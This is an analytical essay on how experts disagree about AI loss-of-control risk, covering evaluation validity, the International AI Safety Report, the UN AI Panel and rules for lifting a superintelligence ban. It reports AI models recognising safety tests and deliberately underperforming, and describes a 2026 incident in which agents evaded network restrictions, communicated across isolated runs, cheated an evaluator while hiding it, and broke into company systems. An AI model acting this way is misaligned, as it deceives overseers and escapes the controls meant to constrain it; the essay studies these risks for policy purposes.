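Passing a safety test can be weak evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose evaluators think a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes their test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, but still passes only 20% of the time when it doesn't. It will pass 92% of the time overall,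 almost as often as a safe model, so a pass will raise the chance that the model is safe only to 51%.

Failures also become harder to interpret. If a model does something dangerous in an artificial scenario, a sceptic can say that it was playing along with an obvious fiction. So the same test may not change the minds of either sceptics or people who are worried about AI risk.

This weakens the best crux that the forecasters found. The concerned group expected to worry less if evaluators spent years looking for dangerous abilities and did not find them, but a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly on it. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, study how models behave in ordinary use, or examine their internal workings. Experts would have to agree on whether those methods work before they could agree on what the results mean.

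### A conditional statement about control

Experts who cannot agree on a probability can still say how their advice would change with the evidence. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of this approach. In the pilot, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted AI's effects on society under several hypothetical conditions.

The same could be done for the dispute about control. Let X be the finding, by 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. Let a catastrophe be an event in which AI directly kills more than 10% of the world's population, a threshold that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also used. The numbers here are invented:

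| | Concerned expert | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find X | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they find X | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they don't | 10% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of a catastrophe | 22% | 0.6% |

A government also has to decide how much risk it will accept. If it sets the limit at 1%, the two experts could both sign this statement:

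- If evaluators find X, then the risk is above the limit, and governments should not allow more capable systems until someone shows how to control them.
- If evaluators do not find X, using tests that the systems could not recognise, then the risk is above the limit on the concerned expert's assumptions and below it on the sceptic's. The experts should publish those assumptions, including how likely each thinks it is that the tests missed something.

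If evaluators find X, the gap between the experts' estimates grows from about 21 percentage points to 25, but the experts give the same advice. If evaluators don't find X, the gap shrinks to about 10 points, but the experts give conflicting advice. So experts can agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk, and evidence that brings their estimates closer can still leave them divided over what to do.

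The 1% limit is a value judgement that people would argue about. Some of the sceptical forecasters thought a 1% risk was high, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Supporters of the third position might reject the whole statement because it counts deaths and leaves out who holds power over the technology. They could add a condition that if a few companies control the most capable systems, governments should limit those companies' power whether or not evaluators find X.

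## How international AI assessments handle disagreement

Governments receive two international assessments of AI risk, and Yoshua Bengio helps lead both. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the report, and the second edition followed in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on a security incident in September.

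### Who decides what the reports say

Governments must agree on every line of an IPCC summary, but they have no such power over the Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than 30 people wrote the second edition and that outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, which need not represent the views of any contributor, including the chair.

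Because nobody has to endorse the report's conclusions, contributors have one less motive to hide disagreement. This may also have helped to recruit people who disagree. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence; Arvind Narayanan, who thinks institutions will determine how quickly AI has effects; and Daron Acemoglu, who has objected to the pursuit of machines that outperform people. But the report includes no minority statements, so readers cannot find out whether any adviser objected to a particular passage.

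The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members for three years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They call the contents "a broad consensus among its members" but say that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They also describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

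This disclaimer is honest, but it would be equally true whether two members or 15 rejected a finding. Readers also cannot tell which findings the members disagreed about.

The two assessments are not independent. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the Panel. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims, including that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they may act badly if they act early and too late if they wait for good evidence. When a claim appears in both assessments, a minister should not count it as two separate confirmations.

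### Loss of control in the Safety Report

The first edition reported that experts disagreed about whether AI might escape human control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity".

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think they are implausible, because they expect either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

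That conclusion is close to the middle opinion in the first edition. An expert who is sure that AI will never have the necessary capabilities would call the likelihood negligible, not uncertain. The conclusion replaces a disagreement between experts, some of whom are confident, with a single statement that the answer is unknown.

They do explain where the disagreement comes from. Experts expect different things about what AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The chapter discusses each of these in turn, and its main points fit into a small table:

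| | The risk is higher if | The risk is lower if |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI agents learn to evade oversight and carry out long plans | They never combine these abilities reliably |
| Behaviour | More capable systems exploit more flaws in their training | Researchers find training methods that prevent this |
| Deployment | Competition leads companies to grant wide access with weak safeguards | Operators limit access, and monitoring works |

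However, the writers do not connect these assumptions to the experts who hold them, except in the brief description of the sceptics. Even there, they don't say how many doubt AI's capabilities and how many trust monitoring, though the same news should affect these sceptics differently. If an AI agent disabled its monitoring, a sceptic who had relied on monitoring should worry more, but one who thinks that AI will never manage long plans might not.

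Separating the three factors also helps to explain why experts' estimates are so far apart. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three to go badly. One expert puts the chance of each going badly at 60%, given that the earlier ones have, and another puts it at 10%. Their overall estimates are 22% (0.6³) and 0.1% (0.1³), so a sixfold difference at each step becomes a 216-fold difference in the result. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study were almost that far apart.

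Bengio and colleagues also limited the chapter to cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control. It leaves out "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves, though another chapter covers some of this. The second edition also dropped several subjects from the first, including bias, privacy and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. The report states these choices openly, so readers know to look elsewhere for the missing subjects.

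#### Scenarios and jobs

The second edition adds scenarios and forecasts that draw on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Between now and 2030, AI progress could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This advice is partly conditional because the slowdown and the acceleration each come with a possible cause. But the loss-of-control chapter doesn't explain how the danger would differ between the three paths, except to note that automated AI research could make it arrive sooner.

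The chapter on jobs handles disagreement better. Some economists predict that AI will have little effect on total employment, while others think it could greatly reduce wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear, so officials can watch for evidence on both.

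### Many economic forecasts and one future for the technology

The UN Panel also reports a wide range of economic forecasts. Several concern total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Forecast | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Conservative | AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years |
| Intermediate | GDP is 5–7% higher after ten years |
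| Full automation | Output rises about tenfold, while real wages fall sharply |
| Median of a large expert survey | 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly |

This is plural advice, but it is hard to use because the figures are not directly comparable. "Less than 1%" is a total for ten years, while "1.2%" is an annual rate, which would add up to nearly 13% over a decade. The Panel also describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity in its main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote, which can include growth that AI didn't cause.

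The advice is only partly conditional. The Panel explains that forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and whether it will create new tasks. But it doesn't say which assumptions produce the conservative forecast and which produce the intermediate one.

A more useful finding in the same footnote is that most of the disagreement in the expert survey was within scenarios rather than between them. Experts who assumed the same rate of AI progress still gave very different economic forecasts. The Panel infers that they disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI. That is plausible, but the finding shows only that they disagree about something other than the speed of AI progress.

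The Panel, however, describes a single sequence for the technology itself, under the heading "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories". In the short term, companies build larger models and early agents. In the medium term, networks of agents appear, along with systems that can reason about causes. In the long term, it describes "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and "exponential acceleration of the technology". The Panel mentions shortages of energy and data, but describes no future in which they stop progress. It gives no dates or probabilities and reports no dissent. Five months earlier, the Safety Report, which had the same chair, had treated a plateau as plausible.

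The Panel also settles one disagreement too quickly. It cites a study that found a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It calls this evidence that the same technology has different effects in different countries. But Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both the United States and Denmark that found no overall effect on employment, and other research that found losses among young workers. The results may therefore differ because researchers studied different groups of workers. A government that accepted the Panel's explanation might copy Danish labour policy when it should be examining how AI affects its own young people.

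### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen, in specific laboratory settings, rudimentary forms of the capabilities needed for loss of control. That account was soon out of date. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The UN Panel examined these events in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published on 21 September.

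The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), says the brief separates what the incident shows from what might follow. The Panel bases its account of the incident on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR. It then considers how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious trouble with more capable agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, but it warns readers not to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Experts can therefore accept the whole account of the incident and still reject the extrapolation.

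The press release separates the two less clearly. It offers one interpretation in which people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and a more worrying one in which current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals. But it also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a conclusion that goes well beyond one incident.

The Panel and the Safety Report also define "loss of control" differently. The Panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents did not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped them. Whether they met the Panel's depends on what "reliably" means. Two experts could give very different probabilities for loss of control simply because they used definitions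 from different reports.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel's brief frames a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do, since they had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak rules. They would rather make companies legally liable, which would not require settling the dispute over catastrophic risk.

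They quote the brief's description of that dispute, in which some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" exists. This description does not link either view to the assumptions behind it, although the Safety Report does give the sceptics' reasons.

According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel called liability an established way to make companies bear some of the costs of unsafe activity, but found it difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. The Panel also wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows "from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It therefore considered the company's role, though its critics are right that it gave most of its attention to the agents.

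The two explanations are compatible, since weak security can explain how the agents got out and their training can explain why they tried. But they call for different remedies. If security was the main problem, liability and ordinary engineering standards might be enough. If training was the main problem, a careful company could still build an agent that breaks its rules. The Panel could have set out both explanations with the evidence for each and the policies that would follow.

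### A definition that leaves out the developers

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a similar problem in the preliminary report's first chapter. The Panel defines AI systems there as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions and finds that people have gradually disappeared from them:

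| Definition | Where the objectives come from | Whether people design the system's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated ("explicit or implicit") | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated ("explicit or implicit") | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Objectives not mentioned | Not mentioned |

How people define AI can influence a debate before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records. Someone who thinks of AI as a machine that perceives, learns and acts will probably ask why the agent did it and how to train a better one. They are more likely to ask who gave it permission to delete records if they think of AI as a product that people design for a purpose. Both questions are worth asking, but only the second is directly about what the company or the hospital did.

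The Panel's own text clearly shows that its members did not forget about developers. The Panel says that the main drivers of harm in the information system are "design and deployment decisions", a line that Salvaggio praises. It also says that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it complains that companies largely design the methods for testing their own systems. The members chose a broad definition because current AI systems have different designs but all learn from data.

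Salvaggio partly blames Bengio's concern with existential risk for the wording. The comparison of definitions doesn't support this very well, since the OECD had removed "human-defined" three years earlier. The stronger point is that lawmakers may copy a UN definition without the chapters that balance it. The Panel could guard against this by printing a second definition that includes developers and explaining when each is useful. It could also say whether any of its 40 members had wanted a second definition.

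### The US vote and the Panel's legitimacy

The General Assembly set up the Panel in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The Panel had not yet met, so the objection was not to its findings. But the American vote could limit the Panel's influence, because American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models that the Panel counted for 2025. The United States is also missing from the Safety Report's list of countries that nominated advisers, which includes China, India and the UK.

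Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that a body like the Panel needs both political legitimacy, so that governments listen to it, and scientific credibility, which requires independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

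The Panel has more freedom than the IPCC. According to its press release, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so delegates cannot delete statements they find politically awkward. But no government has agreed to the findings either, so any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis also raises doubts about the Panel's independence from industry, since four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Each member has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. That promise is useful, but an employee can share an employer's outlook without being told to. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence.

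The most important gap in how the UN Panel handles disagreement is in its rules. The IPCC's member governments decide how it prepares reports and manages conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the UN Panel did not specify how to set such rules, because governments could not agree on a detailed text. The preliminary report describes no procedure for members to record a dissent. The Panel also works quickly, producing annual reports and briefs that receive less scrutiny, so a dissenter has little time to persuade the others.

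### What is still missing

Both bodies already give some plural advice. The Safety Report comes closer to Stirling's model because it usually explains why experts disagree and sometimes states what each side assumes. The UN Panel has a more explicit mandate to report disagreement but follows it unevenly, giving a range of forecasts for the economy but only one future for the technology.

Neither body shows how widely experts hold each view of loss of control. "Some" and "others" could mean half the field each, or nearly everyone and a handful of dissenters. Surveys could give rough figures if respondents defined loss of control the same way.

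The two bodies also say little about values when they discuss expert disagreement over loss of control. They present it as disagreement about what will happen, but a government also needs to know how much risk people would accept for the benefits and who they think should decide.

Both bodies avoid recommending policies, which may be why they rarely say which actions follow from which views. Conditional advice would not break that rule, because each government would still decide what to believe and how much risk to accept. The Panel could write that a government that expects monitoring to fail, and will accept only a very small risk of catastrophe, has reason to restrict more capable agents. It could add that a government that expects monitoring to work could reasonably choose incident reporting and liability instead.

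The Panel could start with its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Before drafting, the Panel's 40 members could privately write down their views on the ten or so most important findings, with their reasons. The Panel could then publish the answers anonymously beside the agreed text. Governments would learn what "broad consensus" meant within the Panel, though the answers would not represent AI researchers in general.

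## Does lifting a superintelligence ban require a single verdict?

Governments that have banned superintelligence must either keep the ban or lift it, but an expert panel can still advise them by publishing its members' separate views. Defenders of consensus could say that such advice fails because a ban can't be both in force and not in force, but this objection confuses what a government does with what experts believe.

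### Decision, rule and verdict

The decision is the government's choice to keep or lift the ban. The decision rule is the method for turning experts' judgements into that choice, such as a vote that needs the support of four-fifths of a panel. The verdict would be a joint claim by scientists, such as "superintelligence will be safe".

Governments have to decide whether to lift the ban, and they have good reason to publish a rule for that decision in advance, so that companies, citizens and other countries know what could end the ban. They can do both without a single verdict from scientists. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its members' disagreements and still sets one interest rate, and a drug regulator can approve a medicine even when its outside advisers disagree. A verdict also might not settle the decision, because governments could disagree about whether to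 accept a 0.5% chance of catastrophe even if every scientist agreed on that figure.

Stirling and other STS scholars object to the verdict, but they have no general objection to decision rules.

The Statement's signatories want a prohibition that is "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. These are minimum requirements, so governments could keep the ban even if both were met, for instance because narrower AI systems already provided most of the benefits.

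It is less clear whether "broad scientific consensus" requires a joint statement from scientists or whether a count of their individual views would be enough. The signatories have not said, and their comments suggest they would give different answers.

### What the signatories expect

Hardin quotes several signatories on what should happen before anyone builds superintelligence. thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also signed and gave his own interpretation.

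| Signatory | What would have to be true first |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientists know how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" |
| Stuart Russell | Developers take "adequate safety measures" |
| Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official | Developers and their funders know that AI cannot escape human control |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | The risk of everyone dying is "very low", though not zero |
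| Stephen Fry, an actor | Apparently nothing would be enough, because he thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition |

Bengio's condition is much stricter than Russell's. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although its text calls for a "prohibition". He might accept a licensing system in which each developer shows its evidence to a regulator, without a poll of scientists. Wolfsthal's condition concerns what developers know, which could leave the judgement to companies that want to go ahead. None of these comments gives the share of scientists who would have to agree.

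The Statement also requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is a prediction about people's conduct. A safety method might work in a careful laboratory but fail in a company rushing to beat a competitor. Computer scientists could judge the method, but they have no special knowledge of whether the company would follow it. A panel judging this prediction would also need people who study organisations, regulation and security.

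Critics doubt that any version of the condition could work. According to thezvi, Dean Ball said that such a policy, once spelled out, "would not feel nice to sign" because enforcing it would take a global organisation with enormous power. Sriram Krishnan, who was advising the White House on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

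Probably very few technologies have had a scientific consensus that they were safe, but most were never banned, so governments had no ban to lift. New medicines are a closer comparison because companies may not sell them until a regulator is satisfied. The regulator doesn't have to show that scientists in general agree, which suggests that a government can require strong evidence of safety without requiring consensus.

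### Why a ban might need wide agreement

The best reason to require wide agreement is that some mistakes would be permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how governments could put the Statement's prohibition into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, and they think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not AI systems capable enough to disempower people permanently.

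Wrongly keeping the ban is easier to correct than wrongly lifting it, because a government can lift the ban the following year but may never get the chance to restore it. The delay could still do great harm, since people might die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured.

A simple majority rule is risky, particularly if governments survey experts repeatedly. Suppose 48% of AI experts think the danger is low enough to lift the ban, and every year a government surveys a new random sample of 100. By chance, about 31% of such surveys would find a majority in favour. Even if nobody changed their mind for five years, there would be about an 84% chance of at least one such majority, which would be enough to end the ban. If the rule required 80% support, chance would almost never produce that result. Larger samples would also help, but they wouldn't protect against opinions that swing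 for a year and then swing back, as forecasts of when AGI will arrive did between 2025 and 2026.

The harm would also fall on everyone. Experts in one country might come to trust its leading company because they had trained or hoped to work there. If experts from many countries agreed, national loyalty would be a less likely explanation for their agreement. This applies Miller's argument for social diversity to countries.

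Finally, governments that don't trust one another need a condition they can all check. If the United States and China could each decide when the science was good enough, either could announce that its own scientists were satisfied and start training. A shared test would make that harder. But this argument supports a clear rule more than a joint verdict, because an inspector can check how a list of named experts answered a published question but can't check whether "broad consensus" exists until someone defines it.

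Together, these arguments justify a high threshold that experts from several countries meet more than once, but not a requirement that the experts issue a joint statement.

### The value judgement in "safely"

Whether a technology is safe depends partly on how much risk people will accept. In a 1953 article, the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

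Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could estimate the likelihood from their calculations, but deciding what chance of destroying the world was acceptable required a judgment beyond physics.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence supports that number, and that this takes the same kind of judgement. He may be right in principle, but deciding that the evidence supports an estimate of 1% is a much smaller value judgement than deciding that everyone should live with a 1% chance of catastrophe.

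For example, suppose two experts each put the chance of human extinction at 0.5%. One calls superintelligence safe because she thinks it would reduce other dangers by more than that. The other multiplies 0.5% by eight billion people, gets 40 million expected deaths, and calls it unsafe. They agree about the risk but would vote in opposite ways. A third expert might put the chance at 5% but vote with the first because he hopes for enormous benefits. If a panel voted only on whether superintelligence is "safe", outsiders could not tell which disagreements were about facts.

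People on different sides of the debate accept that some risk will remain. thezvi doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. If they applied the same standard to AI, their limit would be around 0.1% or lower. thezvi and Amodei give no numbers, so nobody can tell whether they would accept the same risk.

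### Who gains when experts disagree

The effect of disagreement depends on whether a ban already exists. Lawmakers have begun to propose one, and in September *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the British bill, put forward by the MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

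A requirement for consensus protects whatever policy is already in place, as Beatty and Moore noted about unanimity. If a government refused to ban superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was dangerous, companies could keep developing it while scientists disagreed. If a ban were already in force and could be lifted only once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the same disagreement would keep the ban in place.

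Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Governments usually expect those who want a restriction to justify it. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is an exception because a mistake could kill everyone. Rudner's reasoning supports them, since a more serious mistake calls for stronger evidence. But a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could accept that reasoning and still oppose the ban.

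A ban that could be lifted only by consensus might also last for decades. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, says that scientific consensus on global warming came about eighty years after Arrhenius's estimate of it. If agreement about superintelligence took half as long, a ban that began in 2027 would last until 2067.

If every expert had to agree, one expert could prolong the ban indefinitely. Some signatories object to superintelligence for reasons that safety research couldn't address. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, calls it immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. An expert who shared this view might keep finding new technical faults because no other objection would count.

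The opposite pressure would probably grow each year, as companies lost more potential income and patients waited longer for possible treatments. Ministers might then press a panel to declare that scientists agreed. If the panel had to produce a joint statement, its members could choose vague wording that each interpreted differently, as the delegates in Cairo did. Disagreement would be harder to disguise if every member had to publish a number and give reasons for it.

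### The same experts under different rules

The decision can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose a government asks 100 experts to estimate the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if the government lifted the ban, and it will accept a chance of no more than 1%.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 15% |
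| 60% | 5% |

The first two groups, 65% of the experts, give estimates within the limit. To find the average estimate, the government multiplies each estimate by the share of experts who gave it and adds up the results:

(0.40 × 0.1%) + (0.25 × 1%) + (0.15 × 5%) + (0.15 × 20%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 7.04%

It could also use the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer because extreme estimates affect it less. For 100 experts, this means multiplying the estimates together and taking the hundredth root.

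| Rule | What the government finds | Lift the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 65% of experts are within the limit | Yes |
| Median | The middle estimate is 1% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.97% | Yes |
| Two-thirds majority | 65% are within the limit | No |
| 80% supermajority | 65% are within the limit | No |
| Average | 7.04% | No |
| Veto for any group | Three groups are above the limit | No |

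Several of these results are very close. The median is exactly at the limit, so the ban would stay if the law said "below 1%" instead of "no more than 1%". Two more experts within the limit would make a two-thirds majority. If the government took the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, as some forecasters do, it would get 1.06% and keep the ban.

The rules differ because they measure different things. A majority vote shows what most experts think, but not how worried the others are. The result would be the same whether the minority all said 2% or all said 99%. The average is more useful to a government that can't tell which experts are right. If it considers all 100 equally likely to be right, it should put the chance of catastrophe at 7%, even though most experts put it at 1% or less.

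However, the average has a serious weakness, because a few experts could keep the ban in place by exaggerating. The five who said 60% contribute 3 of the 7 percentage points. Under majority rule, nobody gains by exaggerating, because an expert who says 2% counts as much as one who says 99%.

The limit matters as much as the rule. The next table shows the lowest limit at which each rule would lift the ban. It includes Vickers's 95% threshold.

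| Rule | Lowest limit that would lift the ban |
|---|---|
| Simple majority, median or geometric mean | About 1% |
| Two-thirds majority or 80% supermajority | 5% |
| Average | About 7% |
| 95% agreement | 20% |
| Veto for any group | 60% |

With a limit of 0.1%, every rule would keep the ban. With a limit of 20%, only the veto would.

"Broad scientific consensus" could mean 80%, 90% or 95% agreement, and it is only one of many thresholds a government could apply to the same set of opinions. No experiment on AI could show which threshold is correct. The choice is political because it depends on how people weigh the harm of lifting the ban too early against the harm of lifting it too late. Legislators should choose both the limit and the rule before anyone surveys the experts, so that they can't look at the results and pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

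They would also need to decide who counted as an expert. If the organisers had invited 30 more people who all put the chance at 20%, the 65 experts within the limit would have been half the panel instead of a majority. Someone who wanted 80% of the panel within the limit could instead add 75 people who put the chance at 0.1%, and large AI companies employ more than enough researchers to supply them.

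Real opinions could be further from agreement than those in the example. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If experts still felt that way, an 80% supermajority rule with a 1% risk limit would keep the ban, no matter how confident the other 62% were. But the respondents answered before any ban or decades of extra safety research, which could change many minds.

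A government could therefore meet the Statement's condition without asking for a joint verdict. It might require 80% of a panel to estimate, in two surveys a year apart, that the risk is within a limit set by the legislature. To guard against shared interests, it could also require 80% agreement among members with no financial tie to AI companies. The panel would publish every member's estimate and reasons. People could reasonably call that level of agreement a broad scientific consensus, and the published estimates and reasons would map the remaining disagreement.

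### Choosing by regret

A government could also decide without probabilities by using minimax regret, the rule that favoured the low sea wall in the earlier example. It would choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest.

If the government keeps the ban and superintelligence would have been safe, people lose years of better medicine and greater wealth. If it lifts the ban and superintelligence is not safe, people may lose everything. The second regret is larger, so a government that follows minimax regret keeps the ban. This rule gives the most worried experts something close to a veto, because the government would keep the ban whether 5% or 95% of experts expected a catastrophe, as long as it accepted that one was possible.

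The rule gives no answer if keeping the ban could also end in catastrophe. Suppose a secret project might build a dangerous superintelligence during the ban, while a careful public project would have prevented that. Then keeping the ban and lifting it could both lead to the worst possible regret, so the rule ranks them equally. To choose, the government would have to judge how likely each catastrophe is, and it would again need the experts' conflicting estimates.

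### How a negotiated ban might end

Governments that signed a treaty would face this problem. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI systems. Inspectors would track specialised AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a powerful AI chip) outside a monitored facility.

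They are much less precise about how the agreement would end. They say the details are open to debate, and that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
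- a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor

World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

Consensus is only one item on this list, and it is narrower than the consensus in the Statement. Scientists would have to agree that the methods work, and governments would deal separately with who builds the system and how carefully. This division makes better use of what each group knows and removes much of the value judgement from the scientists' task, although they would still have to decide how often a method can fail and still count as working. The record of solved problems is also useful because outsiders can check it without asking what anyone believes.

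An executive council would decide whether to lift the ban. Its first members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree to a change, so that the council can respond quickly. But this would also let two governments end the ban even if most of the world's scientists objected, unless the treaty made the conditions for lifting it binding.

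The council might also have to act before scientists agreed, for example if it believed that someone was about to break the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

This becomes more likely over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, after a little more than four years developers could match a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations with fewer than 10²², which is below the level the coalition would monitor. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. A ban that lasted until scientists reached consensus would need those restrictions to hold until then, perhaps for decades.

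The council could lift the restrictions gradually. Scher and colleagues say governments could change the computing thresholds after the agreement takes effect. For instance, the council might raise the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations once inspections had worked well for several years, then study the new systems before raising it again. Experts would only have to judge whether the next step was acceptable, not superintelligence in general.

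### Two staged proposals from November 2026

On 30 November 2026, leaders of two companies trying to build the most capable AI published step-by-step proposals. Neither proposed a ban on superintelligence.

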